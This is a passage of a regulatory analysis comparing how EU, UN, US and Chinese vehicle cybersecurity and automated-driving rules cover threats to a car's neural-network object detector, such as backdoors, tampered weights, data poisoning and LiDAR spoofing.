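UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official check that a vehicle type must pass before sale in countries that apply the regulation. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), includes amendments up to January 2025. The manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after production ends. The certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also assess the risks, including those from suppliers, protect the vehicle against them and test the protections. The approval authority then runs its own tests on a vehicle, focusing on high risks. The manufacturer must report on new attacks at least once a year.

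The regulation sets no minimum score that a detector must reach. It does not mention training data or model weights, though some entries in its list of threats come close.

| Attack on the detector | Nearest entry in Regulation 155 | Listed protection |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted before release | Software manipulated before the update process | Secure update procedures |
| Copied weights | Extraction of proprietary software | Access control |
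| Altered weights | Falsified settings of key functions | Access control |
| Opened debug port | Leftover development access | Good development practice and testing |
| Laser aimed at the LiDAR | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Measures against unauthorised access |

Some of these protections would not stop the attack. Secure update procedures deliver a backdoored model as reliably as a clean one, and someone who shines a laser from the pavement doesn't need access to the system. Another entry, on tampering with monitoring systems, suggests a better protection: comparing data from different sources.

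Despite these gaps, the manufacturer has to consider "any other relevant risk" and find another protection if the listed one is insufficient. The authority's experts therefore need to know enough about neural networks to notice when a risk assessment leaves out the training data.

UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to keep track of the software in their vehicles, check whether an update affects approved functions, and protect updates against tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or a safe state. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, which is broad enough to include a model's weights. Its protections help against a swapped model file. Like the update procedures in Regulation 155, they do not help against a backdoor planted before release.

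In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval, and a parallel global technical regulation that other countries can write into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires a safety management system, tests (in simulation, on tracks and on roads), a safety case, and monitoring after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle can drive safely.

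Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July, and governments have six months from its notification to object. A safety case could naturally cover data poisoning, because a manufacturer that relies on a detector's test results should also explain why it trusts the data behind them.

### What binds carmakers in the EU, the United States and China

| | EU | United States | China |
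|---|---|---|---|
| Main binding rule on vehicle security | UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Connected-vehicle rule | GB 44495-2024 |
| Applies from | July 2024 for all new vehicles (Regulation 155) | Model year 2027 for software, 2030 for communication hardware | January 2026 |
| What it controls | The manufacturer's processes and each vehicle type | Links between suppliers and China or Russia | The manufacturer's processes and the vehicle's technical protection |

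In the EU, Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles since 7 July 2024, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne. The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses the detector's weaknesses more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to fool a model. But the act exempts vehicles under EU type-approval law from most of its provisions, including Article 15. Instead, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI.

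In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards rather than obtaining type approval. The road-safety agency, NHTSA, can order a recall when it finds a defect. Its cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, issued the connected-vehicle rule to prevent China or Russia from using vehicle components to extract data or manipulate cars remotely (*Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, 2025). The rule bans the import and sale of cars whose communication or automated-driving software comes from companies tied to either country. It also bans imports of those companies' communication hardware, starting with model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts without a model year.

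The official text, *ICTS Supply Chain* in the eCFR (2025), mentions neither training data nor weights in its definitions. A compiled detector probably counts as covered software, because it runs on the car's main processor and directly enables automated driving. It is less clear whether a US company's detector would be banned if a Chinese firm had labelled its training scans. The rule exempts most open-source software, which it defines by human-readable source code, and a published file of weights does not obviously meet that definition.

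The rule exempts firmware, and its definition of communication systems leaves out components used only for LiDAR sensing. It therefore does not cover the altered sensor firmware that Hallyburton and Pajic demonstrated or the Chinese-made LiDARs in the 2026 inquiry. Manufacturers must declare that they have checked their suppliers, but a software update alone requires no new declaration, and a poisoned detector from an American supplier would comply with the rule.

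In China, GB 44495-2024 became mandatory on 1 January 2026. Its requirements include a management system and basic technical measures, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The standard's broad approach resembles that of Regulation 155.

Newer Chinese rules deal more specifically with automated driving and AI. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) tracks them, though its compiler used several language models and warns that the guide is not authoritative. It lists GB 44721-2026, a mandatory safety standard for highly automated driving that takes effect in July 2027. It also describes a one-year enforcement campaign that began in August 2026 and includes checks on whether carmakers adequately protect cybersecurity, data and AI.

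On 10 November 2026, a Chinese standards committee published six drafts on AI in vehicles for comment, including one on the information security of AI and one on its data security. Others cover risk assessment and the development and testing of end-to-end models. Among these national rules, the drafts are the most direct attempt at security guidance for the model itself, but they will not be binding even when final.
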